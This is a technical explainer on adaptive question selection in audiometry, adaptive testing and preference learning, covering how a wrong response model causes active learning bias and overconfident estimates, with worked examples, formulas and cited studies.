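# Risks of adaptive query selection when the model of the human is wrong

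## What does an adaptive questioner do, and what does it assume about the person answering?

Adaptive query selection chooses each question based on the answers so far. Audiologists can use it to find the faintest sound a patient can detect, examination boards to grade candidates with fewer questions, and roboticists to learn how a person would like a machine to behave. Researchers have also used it to test language models, so "respondent" here means whoever or whatever answers.

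A statistical adaptive questioner, normally a computer program, relies on a response model, which is an assumed rule that gives the probability of each answer to each question. The rule contains unknown numbers, called parameters, such as a listener's hearing threshold or a candidate's ability. The questioner estimates the parameters from the answers and uses the same rule to choose the next question. If the rule describes the respondent badly, both the estimates and the choice of questions will be worse.

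### The loop

In pure-tone audiometry a listener hears tones of different pitch and intensity and reports each one as audible or inaudible. The aim is the hearing threshold, the lowest intensity that the listener can still perceive. The most common protocol is a simple staircase, which moves the level up in steps of 5 decibels (dB) and down in steps of 10. Cox and de Vries (2021), in *Bayesian Pure-Tone Audiometry Through Active Learning Under Informed Priors*, put a statistical loop in its place. For a single pitch it runs like this:

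1. Before the first tone, the program assigns a probability to every possible threshold. This is the prior. Cox and de Vries fitted theirs to about 141,000 hearing records from the Nordic countries and let it vary with age and gender.
2. For each tone it could play, the program calculates how far the answer would reduce the uncertainty on average. It plays the tone with the highest figure.
3. The listener answers.
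4. The program revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each threshold by the probability that the response model gives to the answer just received, then rescales the products so that they sum to one. The result is the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next tone.
5. The program checks a stopping rule and either ends the test or goes back to step 2.

Cox and de Vries stop asking questions when the estimate is accurate enough, which in practice means when the posterior is narrow enough. The Psychometrics Centre's *Whats' beyond Concerto* (2014), teaching slides on adaptive exams, lists two alternatives, stopping after a fixed number of questions or once the candidate is clearly above or below a pass mark.

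Suppose a listener's hearing threshold is either 20 or 40 dB, with even odds. Under the response model, the listener has a 90% chance of hearing a 30 dB tone if the threshold is 20 dB and a 10% chance if it is 40 dB. The program plays the tone, and the listener reports hearing it. Multiplying each threshold's prior probability by the chance of that response gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for 20 dB and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for 40 dB, so the posterior probability of a 20 dB threshold is 90%. Playing a 70 dB tone would have been a waste of time, because the listener would almost certainly hear it in either case and the odds would stay about even.

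In this example, the questioner used the response model both to rank the 30 dB tone above the 70 dB tone before the listener had heard either, and to turn the listener's answer into a posterior.

### What a question is worth

The usual yardstick for step 2 is expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty about the parameters that a question promises. Uncertainty here means Shannon entropy, written H, which is one bit for an even bet between two possibilities and zero for a certainty. With θ for the unknown parameter, x for the question and y for the answer, Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, give it in two equivalent forms:

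$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H[p(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(y|x)}\big[H[p(\theta|y,x)]\big] = \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)\,p(y|\theta,x)}\big[\log p(y|\theta,x) - \log p(y|x)\big]$$

Here p(y|x) is the predicted chance of each answer, averaged over all the values of θ that are still possible. In the toy case the program starts with one bit of uncertainty. Either answer to the 30 dB tone would leave it with a 90–10 split, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the expected gain from that tone is 0.53 bits. The expected gain from the 70 dB tone is almost zero.

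A good question is one whose answer the program cannot predict now but could predict given θ. Without the second condition, a coin toss would count as a good question, even though it reveals nothing about anyone's hearing. To score a question, the program averages over the answers its response model predicts, weighted by the current posterior, rather than over answers from a real listener.

Adaptive exams more often use an older measure, Fisher information, which describes how strongly the chances of the different answers shift when θ changes slightly:

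$$I(\theta;x) = \mathbb{E}_{p(y|\theta,x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y|\theta,x)}{\partial\theta}\right)^2\right]$$

For a question with a right and a wrong answer, Fisher information reduces to P′(θ)² / (P(θ)[1 − P(θ)]), where P(θ) is the probability of a right answer. Unlike expected information gain, it is calculated at a single value of θ, ideally the true one. That value is unknown during the test, so the program uses its current estimate. Rainforth and colleagues object that this ignores the uncertainty the test is meant to reduce.

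Take the logistic curve with unit slope, P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ−b)), where b is the difficulty of the question. Its derivative is P(1 − P), and the formula collapses to I = P(1 − P). A question that the respondent gets right half the time therefore carries 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 units of information. One that the respondent gets right 98% of the time carries 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02. Information adds up over questions, and the standard error of the estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total. That makes it easy to work out how long a test has to be:

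| Chance of a right answer | Information per question | Questions needed for a standard error of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 45 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 60 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 124 |
| 98% | 0.02 | 567 |

Adaptive methods tend to avoid questions that are very easy or very hard, but this depends on what the method is meant to estimate. *ALINE* (2025), which trains a neural network to select questions, ran a perception test with four unknowns: the threshold, the slope of the curve, and the rates of guessing and inattention. When the targets were threshold and slope, the network chose questions clustered around the estimated threshold. When the targets were guessing and inattention, it chose easy stimuli at the extremes, where a mistake points to inattention rather than poor eyesight or hearing. A program that estimates only the threshold therefore gains little from asking the questions that would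 expose inattention.

### Three response models

Psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli, uses the psychometric function. This curve relates the strength x of a stimulus to the probability of a given response, such as "heard it" or a correct choice. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, write it as

$$\psi(x) = \gamma + (1-\gamma-\lambda)\,F(x;\alpha,\beta)$$

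F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. α sets its position (the threshold) and β sets its steepness. The guess rate γ is the floor, which is 0 in an ideal yes–no task and 0.5 when the respondent must choose between two options. The lapse rate λ accounts for answers given without regard to the stimulus and lowers the ceiling to 1 − λ. In a two-choice task, an inattentive respondent still guesses right half the time, so lapses on 5% of trials lower the ceiling to 97.5%, as *Psychophysical measurements in children* points out.

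*Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) still uses the formula with all four parameters to compare adaptive methods, including descendants of the QUEST and psi procedures. Many applications use fewer parameters. According to *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures*, researchers often set λ to zero to keep simulations simple, and the hearing model of Cox and de Vries has neither a guess rate nor a lapse rate.

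Educational testing relies on item response theory, a family of models that give the probability of a correct answer from a person's ability θ and the properties of question j:

$$P_j(\theta) = c_j + (d_j - c_j)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}}$$

This is the four-parameter logistic model, where b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates weaker from stronger candidates. A weak candidate can still guess right with probability c, and a strong one answers correctly with probability at most d, because of carelessness. Setting d to 1 gives the three-parameter model. Setting c to 0 as well gives the two-parameter model, and the one-parameter or Rasch model also makes a the same for every question. The four-parameter model is the psychometric function with a logistic F, where c corresponds to γ and d to 1 − λ.

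According to the Psychometrics Centre, standard adaptive tests assume that a single trait drives performance, that answers are independent of one another once ability is given, and that higher ability never lowers the chance of a right answer. In practice, the tests also treat the questions' properties as known, although testers have estimated them beforehand from other people's answers. The same goes for AI respondents. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) calibrated their questions on one group of language models and used them to rank others.

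For questions about what a person wants, the standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which roboticists also call the noisily rational model. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, show people two possible movements of a robot or a car, A and B, and ask which they prefer. The model gives each movement a reward R = w·φ, a weighted sum of features φ that the designer has listed in advance. The weights w are the unknowns. The chance that the person picks A is

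$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot(\varphi(A)-\varphi(B))}}$$

The program assumes that a person is equally likely to choose either of two equally good movements, and that they pick the better one more reliably as the gap in reward widens. After each answer, it updates its posterior over w and looks for the pair with the highest expected information gain. It searches for one pair or one batch at a time because planning the best sequence of questions is intractable in general and the greedy method works well in practice.

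### What the method delivers when the response model is right

Adaptive questioning is meant to reach the same answer with fewer questions, and solid theory supports this. Paninski (2005), in *Asymptotic Theory of Information-Theoretic Experimental Design*, compared a program that chooses questions to maximise information with one that draws them at random from a fixed distribution. If some value of θ describes the respondent exactly and certain smoothness conditions hold, the posterior converges on the true value, and in the long run the adaptive estimate is at least as precise as the random one. With a single parameter, this is because random questions provide the average Fisher information, while the adaptive program eventually asks the question that provides the most. Kujala (2015), in *Asymptotic optimality of myopic information-based strategies for Bayesian adaptive estimation*, found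 Paninski's proofs incomplete, supplied new ones, and showed that in the long run no other way of choosing questions leaves a smaller overall spread in the posterior than the greedy one.

Paninski calculates that the advantage of adaptive over random questions grows roughly in proportion to the steepness of the psychometric function. In the limit where the respondent never wavers, each answer halves the remaining range, so the error shrinks exponentially with the number of questions instead of as the inverse of its square root. For exactly one S-shaped curve, a piece of a sine wave, every question on the rising part is equally informative, so adaptive selection gains nothing over random questions confined to that part.

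Practical results fit the theory. *Audiogram Estimation Performance Using Auditory Evoked Potentials and Gaussian Processes* describes an adaptive hearing test that reads the brain's electrical response to sound, so that the patient need not answer at all. In 31 people it halved the test time per frequency relative to examiners who inspected the recordings by eye, with a median error of 0 dB against thresholds from ordinary listening tests. Balkır and colleagues ranked language models with 2% of the usual questions, and their rankings agreed better with the full results than rankings from random questions at the same cost. (The one-time calibration pays for itself only after about 70 model evaluations.)

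Even here, the guarantees concern long tests, and adaptive tests are short by design. *Estimating psychometric functions from adaptive designs* (2022) shows that adaptive selection introduces a bias in small samples, especially in the slope. Simulations can also make the method look better than it is. Cox and de Vries tested theirs on 200 real hearing profiles, but they generated the "audible" and "inaudible" answers from the program's own response model. Their test measures how fast the method works when a listener's answers follow that model, but not whether real listeners' answers do.

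### How a response model can be wrong

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces how the respondent really answers. In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) write f(x) for the respondent's true distribution of answers to question x and m(x, θ) for the model's. Under misspecification, no θ makes the two equal. A bad prior is a much smaller problem because a true parameter value still exists, and enough answers will correct the prior as long as it leaves some probability around that value.

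Even when the model is wrong, one parameter value still fits best. Sloman and colleagues define it as the value whose predictions come closest to the respondent's behaviour over the target distribution, the mix of cases in which the results will be used. An adaptive program asks about a different mix, which gives rise to active learning bias. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) points out that expected information gain, which the program uses to value questions, can also favour questions that look highly informative under the assumed model but turn out not to be informative with the real respondent.

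The simplest way a model can be wrong is to assume a curve of the wrong shape. In an example from Sloman and colleagues, answers follow x² on average, but the model allows only straight lines, βx. Each line meets the parabola only at x = 0 and x = β.

Even a few lapses can badly distort the results if the model ignores them. Wichmann and Hill give the example of an observer who completes six blocks of 50 trials in a two-choice visual task. In the block with the strongest stimulus, the observer answers every trial correctly except the last, when they blink and guess wrong. If the experimenter has fixed the lapse rate at zero, this one answer in 300 cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560. A curve with a ceiling of 100% makes an error on such an easy trial almost impossible, so the whole curve has to flatten to fit it. If the lapse rate can vary between 0 and 0.06, the slope is 1.062. The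 stimulus levels in this example were not chosen adaptively, but Cox and de Vries expect that an adaptive program would also have difficulty recovering from accidental answers unless its model allows for them.

A preference model can predict choices wrongly when it leaves out a feature the person cares about. Suppose a passenger cares about smooth braking, but the designer has listed only speed and distance to other cars. Two rides with the same speed and distance get the same reward whatever the weights, so the model predicts that the passenger is equally likely to pick either one, when in fact the passenger picks the smoother ride every time.

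Answers can also drift as people tire, get used to a stimulus or change their idea of what counts as detecting it. Doll, Veltink and Buitenweg (2015), in *Observation of time-dependent psychophysical functions and accounting for threshold drifts*, simulated detection of a weak electric pulse with a threshold that rose during the test. A model with a fixed threshold recovered the average threshold well, but it fitted one shallow curve to many steep ones, so it underestimated the slope. They then analysed two people chosen because their thresholds had visibly drifted, so the results show what can happen but not how often it does. For one of them, the fixed model gave a threshold of 0.56 milliamperes, while a model with a linear drift gave a rise from 0.09 to 0.95 over ten minutes. The fixed model's slope was about a tenth of the slope from a method that tracked the threshold. Fründ, Haenel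 and Wichmann (2011), in *Inference for psychometric functions in the presence of nonstationary behavior*, found in simulations that such changes in behaviour can make confidence intervals too narrow however many trials the experimenter adds.

Finally, an answer may depend on earlier questions, although the usual models treat answers as independent given the parameters. In exams this happens when several questions refer to the same passage. In perception it can be harder to spot. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* examines decisions in which the previous trial shifts the starting point from which the respondent weighs new evidence. Pooled over many trials, such decisions produce a curve that seems to level off below 100%, as if the respondent were sometimes inattentive. A model with a lapse rate will fit that curve tolerably well over the range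 tested, even though inattention did not cause its shape, and the misfit shows only with stimuli stronger than those tested.

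## Why can choosing the questions enlarge the errors of a wrong model?

The choice of questions affects how quickly the estimate from a correct response model reaches the truth. If the model is wrong, the choice also affects which value the estimate converges to. Suppose two examiners test the same respondent with the same model, but one draws the questions at random and the other picks the most informative ones. They can arrive at different parameter values however many questions they ask.

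MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, derived three measures of how informative a question is. All three assume that the set of candidate models contains the true one, and MacKay warned that this assumption "may prove to be their main weakness".

### Where the estimate ends up

With f for the respondent's true chances of each answer and m for the model's, as before, the usual measure of the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

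$$D_{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,m(x,\theta)\big)=\sum_y f(y|x)\,\log\frac{f(y|x)}{m(y|x,\theta)}$$

The divergence is zero if the model predicts the correct probability for every answer, and positive otherwise. For example, if a respondent says yes 90% of the time and the model predicts 50%, the divergence is 0.37 (with natural logarithms).

Now let q(x) be the query distribution, the share of all questions that are question x. With enough answers, the posterior piles up on the parameter value with the smallest average divergence over the questions asked:

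$$\theta_q=\arg\min_\theta\;\sum_x q(x)\,D_{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,m(x,\theta)\big)$$

*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014), an economic theory of people who use a wrong model to learn from the results of their own actions, explains this by comparing two parameter values. Each answer multiplies the odds of θ₁ against θ₂ by m(y|x, θ₁)/m(y|x, θ₂). The log odds therefore change per question by the average logarithm of this ratio, which equals the weighted divergence of θ₂ minus that of θ₁. If θ₁ is closer to the respondent's behaviour, the log odds in its favour grow in proportion to the number of questions, and the posterior probability of θ₂ shrinks to zero. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved for random samples that the posterior concentrates near the closest value, even in models with infinitely many parameters.

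In an adaptive test, q changes during the test. For correct models, *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016) handles this by averaging the divergence over the shares of measurements made so far. With a wrong model, the closest value can move as those shares change, so the formula gives a definite endpoint only if the query distribution converges.

If the model is correct, the true value θ₀ has the smallest average divergence whatever q is, because its divergence is zero for every question and no divergence can be negative. Tian (2024) gives this argument in *Lecture 3*. However, other values might do equally well on the questions asked. Paninski constructed such a case, in which a respondent has one threshold on the left half of a scale and another on the right, and answers on the left are always a little more informative. A program that maximises information then asks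 only about the left half and never finds the right-hand threshold, while random questions would find both. This requires response curves that jump abruptly, and Paninski's theorem rules it out for smooth ones. Even in this case, the program does not converge on a false value for the right-hand threshold.

If the model is wrong, no parameter value brings every divergence to zero. Lowering the divergence on some questions raises it on others, and q determines how much each question counts. The formula is sure to give the best-fitting parameter only when q matches the target distribution. Questions with q(x) = 0 have no influence. Similarly, *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* notes that experience places no restriction on a person's beliefs about the results of actions they never take, beyond what their model already imposes. An adaptive questioner also chooses q based on its current estimate, which itself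 depends on the earlier questions.

Covariate shift is a mismatch between the cases used to fit a model and the cases it is later used on. Sugiyama (2006) describes active learning as an instance of it. Under covariate shift, ordinary least squares (fitting a curve by minimising the squared errors) is still unbiased if the model is correct, but it can remain biased even with unlimited data if the model is wrong.

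### A parabola and a straight line

In a numerical version of Sloman and colleagues' example of the parabola and the straight line, a question x lies between 0 and 1, the average answer is x², and the noise is normal with a fixed spread σ. The model assumes the same noise but an average answer of bx, so its only parameter is the slope b. The target cases are spread uniformly between 0 and 1.

With normal noise, the divergence at x is (x² − bx)²/2σ². Minimising its average is then ordinary least squares, and the formula becomes

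$$b_q=\frac{\mathbb{E}_q[x^3]}{\mathbb{E}_q[x^2]}$$

For random questions from the target distribution, the slope b is 1/4 divided by 1/3, or 0.75. At this slope, the mean squared error over the target cases, 1/5 − b/2 + b²/3, reaches its minimum of 0.0125.

An answer to question x provides x²/σ² of Fisher information about b. The most informative question is always x = 1, because changing the slope moves the line most at that end. The average answer there is 1, so the estimate converges to b = 1, with a mean squared error of 1/30, or 0.033. This is 2.7 times the error from random questions, and asking more questions only narrows the posterior around the wrong slope.

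| Questions asked | Slope b | Mean squared error over the target cases |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.0125 |
| All at x = 1 | 1.00 | 0.0333 |
| Half uniform, half at x = 1 | 0.94 | 0.0242 |
| All at x = 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.0125 |

Making half of the questions random moves the slope only a quarter of the way back to its value when all questions are random. Asking only question x would give a slope of exactly x, and the estimate is an average of these slopes, weighted by x². This weight is proportional to the Fisher information, so a program that selects the most informative questions also selects those with the most influence on the estimate. A question at x = 1 has three times the average weight of a random question.

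An unrepresentative set of questions can be harmless by luck. Asking only x = 0.75 gives the best possible slope, but nobody would know to pick it without already knowing the parabola.

The program also can't detect the model's error from the answers at x = 1, because the fitted line passes through their average. At x = 0.5, the line predicts 0.5, but the true average is 0.25.

If the program had used the correct model, y = bx², it would have asked the same questions. It would have found b = 1 and predicted correctly everywhere, and its questions would have provided five times as much information per question as random ones.

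### Simulated curves and simulated gamblers

Sloman and colleagues published an early explicit study of active learning bias in Bayesian adaptive design and knew of no previous one. They note that statisticians had shown as early as 1959 that optimising a set of questions in advance produces biased regression estimates when the model is wrong. They compared adaptive questioning with randomly chosen questions, first on curves and then on choices between gambles.

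In the curve simulations, the truth was a parabola with random coefficients over the range 0 to 100, plus noise with a standard deviation of 100. The program's model was a straight line, a parabola or a cubic, and the program asked 100 questions in each of 1,000 simulated experiments. Sloman and colleagues scored its predictions by the log probability they gave to 100 new cases drawn uniformly from the range. With the parabola and the cubic (which includes every parabola as a special case), adaptive questions reduced error faster than random ones, and both reached the level of the best-fitting parameter. With the straight line, adaptive questions led to worse predictions than random ones.

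The straight-line model caused harm because it led the program to ask every respondent the same lopsided list of questions and then fit a line to the answers. Misleading answers did not steer the program towards bad questions. In linear regression with a known noise level, the uncertainty that remains after a question depends on where the program asked it and not on the answer, so the program could have chosen the whole list before the respondent answered anything.

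Sloman and colleagues measured the degree of misspecification as the average divergence that remains at the best-fitting parameter, over the target distribution g:

$$\mathscr{D}=\int D_{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,m(x,\theta^*)\big)\,g(x)\,dx$$

The researchers measured active learning bias as the proportion by which the adaptive program's expected loss exceeds the loss at the best-fitting parameter. This bias grew as the model became more wrong, both when the program fitted a line to a parabola and when it fitted a parabola to a cubic. The researchers had expected this because a more mistaken model would also be more mistaken about which questions are informative. But within each set of simulations the program asked the same questions however wrong the model was, so that cannot be the reason. Instead, a lopsided sample adds more error when the truth is further from the model. The researchers found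 the same pattern when they restricted the questions in other ways.

This relationship holds for a given model, but choosing the questions can add more error to a less wrong model. Suppose the line in the example above has an intercept, so that the model is y = a + bx. The best line is now y = x − 1/6, with a mean squared error of 0.0056 instead of 0.0125. By the usual criterion for two parameters (the determinant of the information matrix), the optimal questions divide equally between x = 0 and x = 1. The line through the average answers at those two points is y = x, the same line as before, with the same error of 0.033. The extra error due to the adaptive program's questions therefore rises from 0.021 to 0.028.

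The most practical finding is that the bias disappeared when Sloman and colleagues repeated the misspecified simulations with a model that assumed a noise standard deviation of 1,000 instead of 100. Adaptive and random questions then ended with almost identical errors. A model that assumes more noise picks slightly different questions, and it also makes broader predictions, which overlap more with the truth. By the researchers' measure, this overlap makes the model less wrong, and the largest misspecification they observed fell from 4.44 to 1.85. Either change could have explained the improvement, so they gave the noisier model the questions that the original model had picked. The bias shrank by nearly the same amount, so almost all of the improvement came from the broader predictions.

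How much it helps to assume more noise depends on what the results are for. With normal noise, a prediction that misses by d lowers the log probability by d²/2σ², so assuming a noise standard deviation ten times as large makes this penalty a hundred times smaller. In the parabola example, a long run of questions at x = 1 leads to b = 1 whatever noise the model assumes, and the mean squared error stays at 0.033. Assuming more noise only increases the stated uncertainty about the same wrong line. That helps someone who relies on the stated uncertainty, but does little for someone who needs an accurate estimate of the parameter, such as a clinician measuring impulsivity. Sloman and colleagues also acknowledge that assuming more noise weakens the conclusions one can draw from a given number of answers.

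Linear regression is an unusual case, since the answers never influence the questions. The researchers therefore turned to risky choice, where they do. Each of 200 randomly generated questions offered a gamble, a chance p of winning an amount G and otherwise losing an amount L, against the certainty of no change. The program assumed expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice, in a deliberately simple form with one unknown, α:

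$$V=p\,G^{\alpha}-(1-p)\,L^{\alpha}$$

The chance of accepting the gamble rises with its value V along a logistic curve. The simulated respondents instead followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better:

$$V=w(p)\,G^{\alpha}-\Lambda\,w(1-p)\,L^{\alpha},\qquad w(p)=e^{-(-\ln p)^{\gamma}}$$

Here Λ, which ranged from 1 to 2, makes losses count more than equal gains, and w distorts the probabilities. Sloman and colleagues chose the settings so that no value of α could match the respondent. They ran the program 1,000 times, with 100 questions per run, and measured how well it predicted the answers to all 200 gambles.

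When the respondents did follow expected utility theory, both methods came close to the lowest achievable error, and the adaptive one got there faster. When they followed prospect theory, the adaptive program's error was systematically higher than the random baseline's. More misspecification generally went with more bias, though the link was weaker than for the curves. Assuming noisier choices again reduced the bias. In another simulation, yes–no answers followed a curved logistic model while the program assumed a straight one. Assuming more noise reduced the bias there too, but never removed it.

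The program can overlook questions that would reveal errors in its model. For example, the model assigns a value of zero to an even chance of winning or losing $10, whatever the value of α, so it always predicts a 50% chance of acceptance. A respondent with α = 0.5 who counts losses double and does not distort probabilities would value the gamble at about −1.6 and have a 17% chance of accepting it. No value of α in the program's model can produce that 17%. But because the predicted answer does not depend on α, the question's expected information gain is exactly zero, and the program would not choose it over any question with a positive expected gain. Random selection would eventually include it.

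All of these respondents were simulated, so the study shows how the bias arises but not how large it is in people. The expected-utility model was also simpler than one a psychologist would normally fit, and a richer model would leave less room for misspecification.

### Splitting the error into parts

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, supplied some of the theory that the simulations lacked. Let f*(x) be the true average answer, f̄(x) the prediction of the best-fitting parameter and f̂(x) the prediction learned from the questions asked. Writing f̂ − f* as (f̂ − f̄) + (f̄ − f*) and squaring gives the mean squared error over the target distribution as

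$$R=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f-f^*)^2\big]}_{\text{misspecification}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-\bar f)^2\big]}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f-f^*)(\hat f-\bar f)\big]}_{\text{interaction}}$$

The misspecification term is the error that comes from the model itself, and no choice of questions can change it. The estimation term measures how far the questions have moved the estimate from the best-fitting value. The interaction term adds to the error when the misspecification and estimation gaps tend to point in the same direction, and reduces it when they tend to point in opposite directions.

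For the straight line with all questions at x = 1, the sum is 0.0125 + 0.0208 + 0 = 0.0333. The interaction term is zero because f̄ is already the best line. If its misfit were correlated with a change in slope, changing the slope would improve it. The interaction term is zero for linear regression in general, so in that case all the harm comes from the estimation term.

In a nonlinear model, by contrast, the interaction can be negative or positive. Suppose two target cases are equally common, and a model with one parameter t predicts cos t for the first and sin t for the second. If the true averages are 0.5 and 0, the best setting is t = 0, which predicts 1 and 0. Unrepresentative questions lead the program to t = 60° instead, which predicts 0.5 and 0.87. The misspecification term is 0.125 and the estimation term is 0.5, but the total is only 0.375 because the shift in t corrects the prediction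 for the first case, making the interaction −0.25. If the true averages are instead 1.5 and 0, the best setting and the first two terms are unchanged, but the same shift moves the first prediction further from the truth. The interaction is then +0.25 and the total is 0.875.

The interaction can offset the estimation error, but it cannot reduce the total error below the misspecification term, at least when the program predicts with a single parameter value. This is because the best-fitting value has, by definition, the smallest error of any value.

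Since nobody can calculate these terms without knowing the truth, Tang and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the error. It has three main ingredients:

- C is the largest ratio, over all questions, between how common a question is in the target distribution and how often the program asks it.
- B is the largest gap between f̄ and f* on any question.
- A is the average of (f̂ − f̄)(f̄ − f*) over the questions asked.

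For n questions, answers no larger than y_max in size and a finite set of |F| candidate models, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$R\;\le\;C\cdot\begin{cases}B^2+\dfrac{224\,y_{\max}^2\log(|F|/\delta)}{3n}-2A & \text{if } A<0\\[2ex] B^2+\dfrac{128\,y_{\max}^2\log(|F|/\delta)}{3n}-\sqrt{3}\,A & \text{if } A\ge 0\end{cases}$$

The term with n vanishes as the answers accumulate, but B² remains, multiplied by C. A negative A raises the limit. It means the estimate has shifted to make up for the model's misfit on the questions asked, as the line with b = 1 does at x = 1, and this shift may not help on other questions.

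The limit requires every question to have some chance of being asked. If the program asks only x = 1, C is infinite and the limit is useless. Reweighting the answers has the same problem. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that when the model is wrong, the best weights in large samples are the ratios of target frequency to observed frequency. If all the answers come from x = 1, there are no answers from the rest of the range to give more weight to.

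Even when the limit applies, it can be far above the actual error. For the straight line with half of the questions uniform and half at x = 1, C is 2, B is 0.25 and A is −0.023. In the long run the limit is 0.22, nine times the actual error of 0.024. Tang and colleagues leave open how tight the limit is. Their proof also assumes that the questions are independent draws from a fixed distribution and that the program settles on the single model that fits its data best. A Bayesian program that picks each question after seeing the last answer meets neither condition, so the result can show which factors matter in adaptive tests but does not guarantee a limit on their error.

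Simulations by Tang and colleagues suggest that error depends on more than how representative the questions are. When a program used a wrong model to locate sound sources, the error of the standard adaptive method rose slowly even as its questions became more representative. The researchers suspect that amplification is the cause. A rule they designed to select error-reducing questions had the lowest error in that task and in a drug-absorption task, even though its questions were the least representative. The rule also had the lowest error when the program fitted a straight line to a parabola, where the interaction term is zero, so at least some of its advantage must come from something other than amplification.

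### The objection from the likelihood principle

A Bayesian might object that none of this should happen, because the way someone picks the questions is irrelevant to what the answers mean. The argument is sound as far as it goes. The probability of the whole record of questions and answers is a product of two kinds of factor, the chance that the program picks each question given the history so far and the chance of each answer given the question and θ:

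$$p(\theta\,|\,\text{record})\;\propto\;p(\theta)\prod_{t} p(x_t\,|\,\text{history})\;m(y_t\,|\,x_t,\theta)$$

The program chooses each question using only the history, not θ, so the probability of each choice given the history is the same for every θ and cancels when the posterior is computed. Two examiners with the same questions and answers must reach the same posterior, even if one used an adaptive program and the other read from a printed list.

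This is an application of the likelihood principle. As Birnbaum stated it in 1962 (quoted by Daniel Steel), two outcomes have the same evidential meaning if they determine the same likelihood function, even if they come from different experiments. Birnbaum derived the principle from two ideas that were much less controversial at the time. One is that results that could have occurred but did not should have no bearing on the evidence.

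The formulation, however, assumes experiments that share a parameter space and have given density functions. It covers how to weigh values of θ against each other once the model is in place, but not whether any of those values describes the respondent. The conclusion that adaptive selection cannot mislead requires the further assumption that a single value θ₀ satisfies m(x, θ₀) = f(x) for every question x, both those the program asks and those for which someone will use the results. Under that assumption, every query distribution that can distinguish the values of θ leads to θ₀. Without it, different query distributions can lead to different values, even though each posterior follows correctly from its own record by Bayes' rule.

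In the parabola example, the program always asks x = 1, so each selection factor equals one and the factors cancel. Even a more sophisticated Bayesian analysis would have no selection effect to correct. The error arises because the meaning of b depends on which questions are asked. It is the slope that best describes answers at x = 1 if the program asks only that question, and the slope that best describes answers across the range if the questions are random.

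A Bayesian can rightly reply that the remedy is a better model, but this concedes that the method depends on having a good one. If the model is y = b₁x + b₂x², it includes the true curve, and the information-optimal questions for a long test divide equally between x = 1 and x = 0.5. The line y = x was furthest from the parabola at x = 0.5, but the program asks there only because someone has already added the x² term to the model. Rainforth and colleagues, who favour the Bayesian approach, accept that its effectiveness depends on how well the model matches reality, and that heuristic methods can be the better choice when nobody can build an accurate model.

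## Why can the questioner become certain of a wrong answer, or never settle?

The spread of a posterior shows how precisely the questions would determine the parameter if the response model were right. If the model is wrong, the spread can still shrink almost to zero around a value far from the best-fitting one.

In the example where the truth is y = x² and the model is y = bx, the spread of the posterior over b depends only on which questions the program asks, not on the answers. Suppose the noise σ is 0.1 and the program asks 100 questions, all at x = 1. With a flat prior, the posterior is then centered around a slope of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1/√100 = 0.01, so the best-fitting slope, 0.75, is 25 standard deviations away.

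A stopping rule based on spread makes this worse. Suppose the test ends once the standard deviation falls to 0.02. Random selection needs 75 questions to reach that point, while the adaptive test needs only 25, all at x = 1, so it appears three times as efficient. But when the adaptive test stops, its estimate is 12.5 standard deviations from the best-fitting slope.

Logistic models behave in much the same way. With a unit slope, the program counts 0.25 units of information for each question that its model gives an even chance of a right answer. If a candidate answers every question by tossing a coin, the program raises its estimate after each right answer and lowers it after each wrong one, in ever smaller steps, until the estimate settles. After about 45 questions it reports an ability with a standard error of about 0.3, although the answers had nothing to do with ability and a second test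 could easily give a very different result. In models with guessing or several unknowns, a surprising answer can temporarily widen the posterior, so the spread does sometimes react to a misfit.

### Why correcting the width does not help

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, worked out what the posterior looks like after many observations when the model is wrong. For smooth models and independent random observations, it approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed answers most probable. That centre still converges to the closest value, but the width is generally wrong. With one parameter and n observations, the two relevant variances are

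$$\text{posterior variance}\approx\frac{1}{nV},\qquad \text{variance of the estimate over repeated tests}\approx\frac{J}{nV^2}$$

V is the curvature of the average divergence at its lowest point, and J is the average square of the derivative of the log-likelihood there. If the model is right, J equals V and the two variances agree. Statisticians call the second expression the sandwich formula because, with several parameters, the matrix J is multiplied on both sides by the inverse of V.

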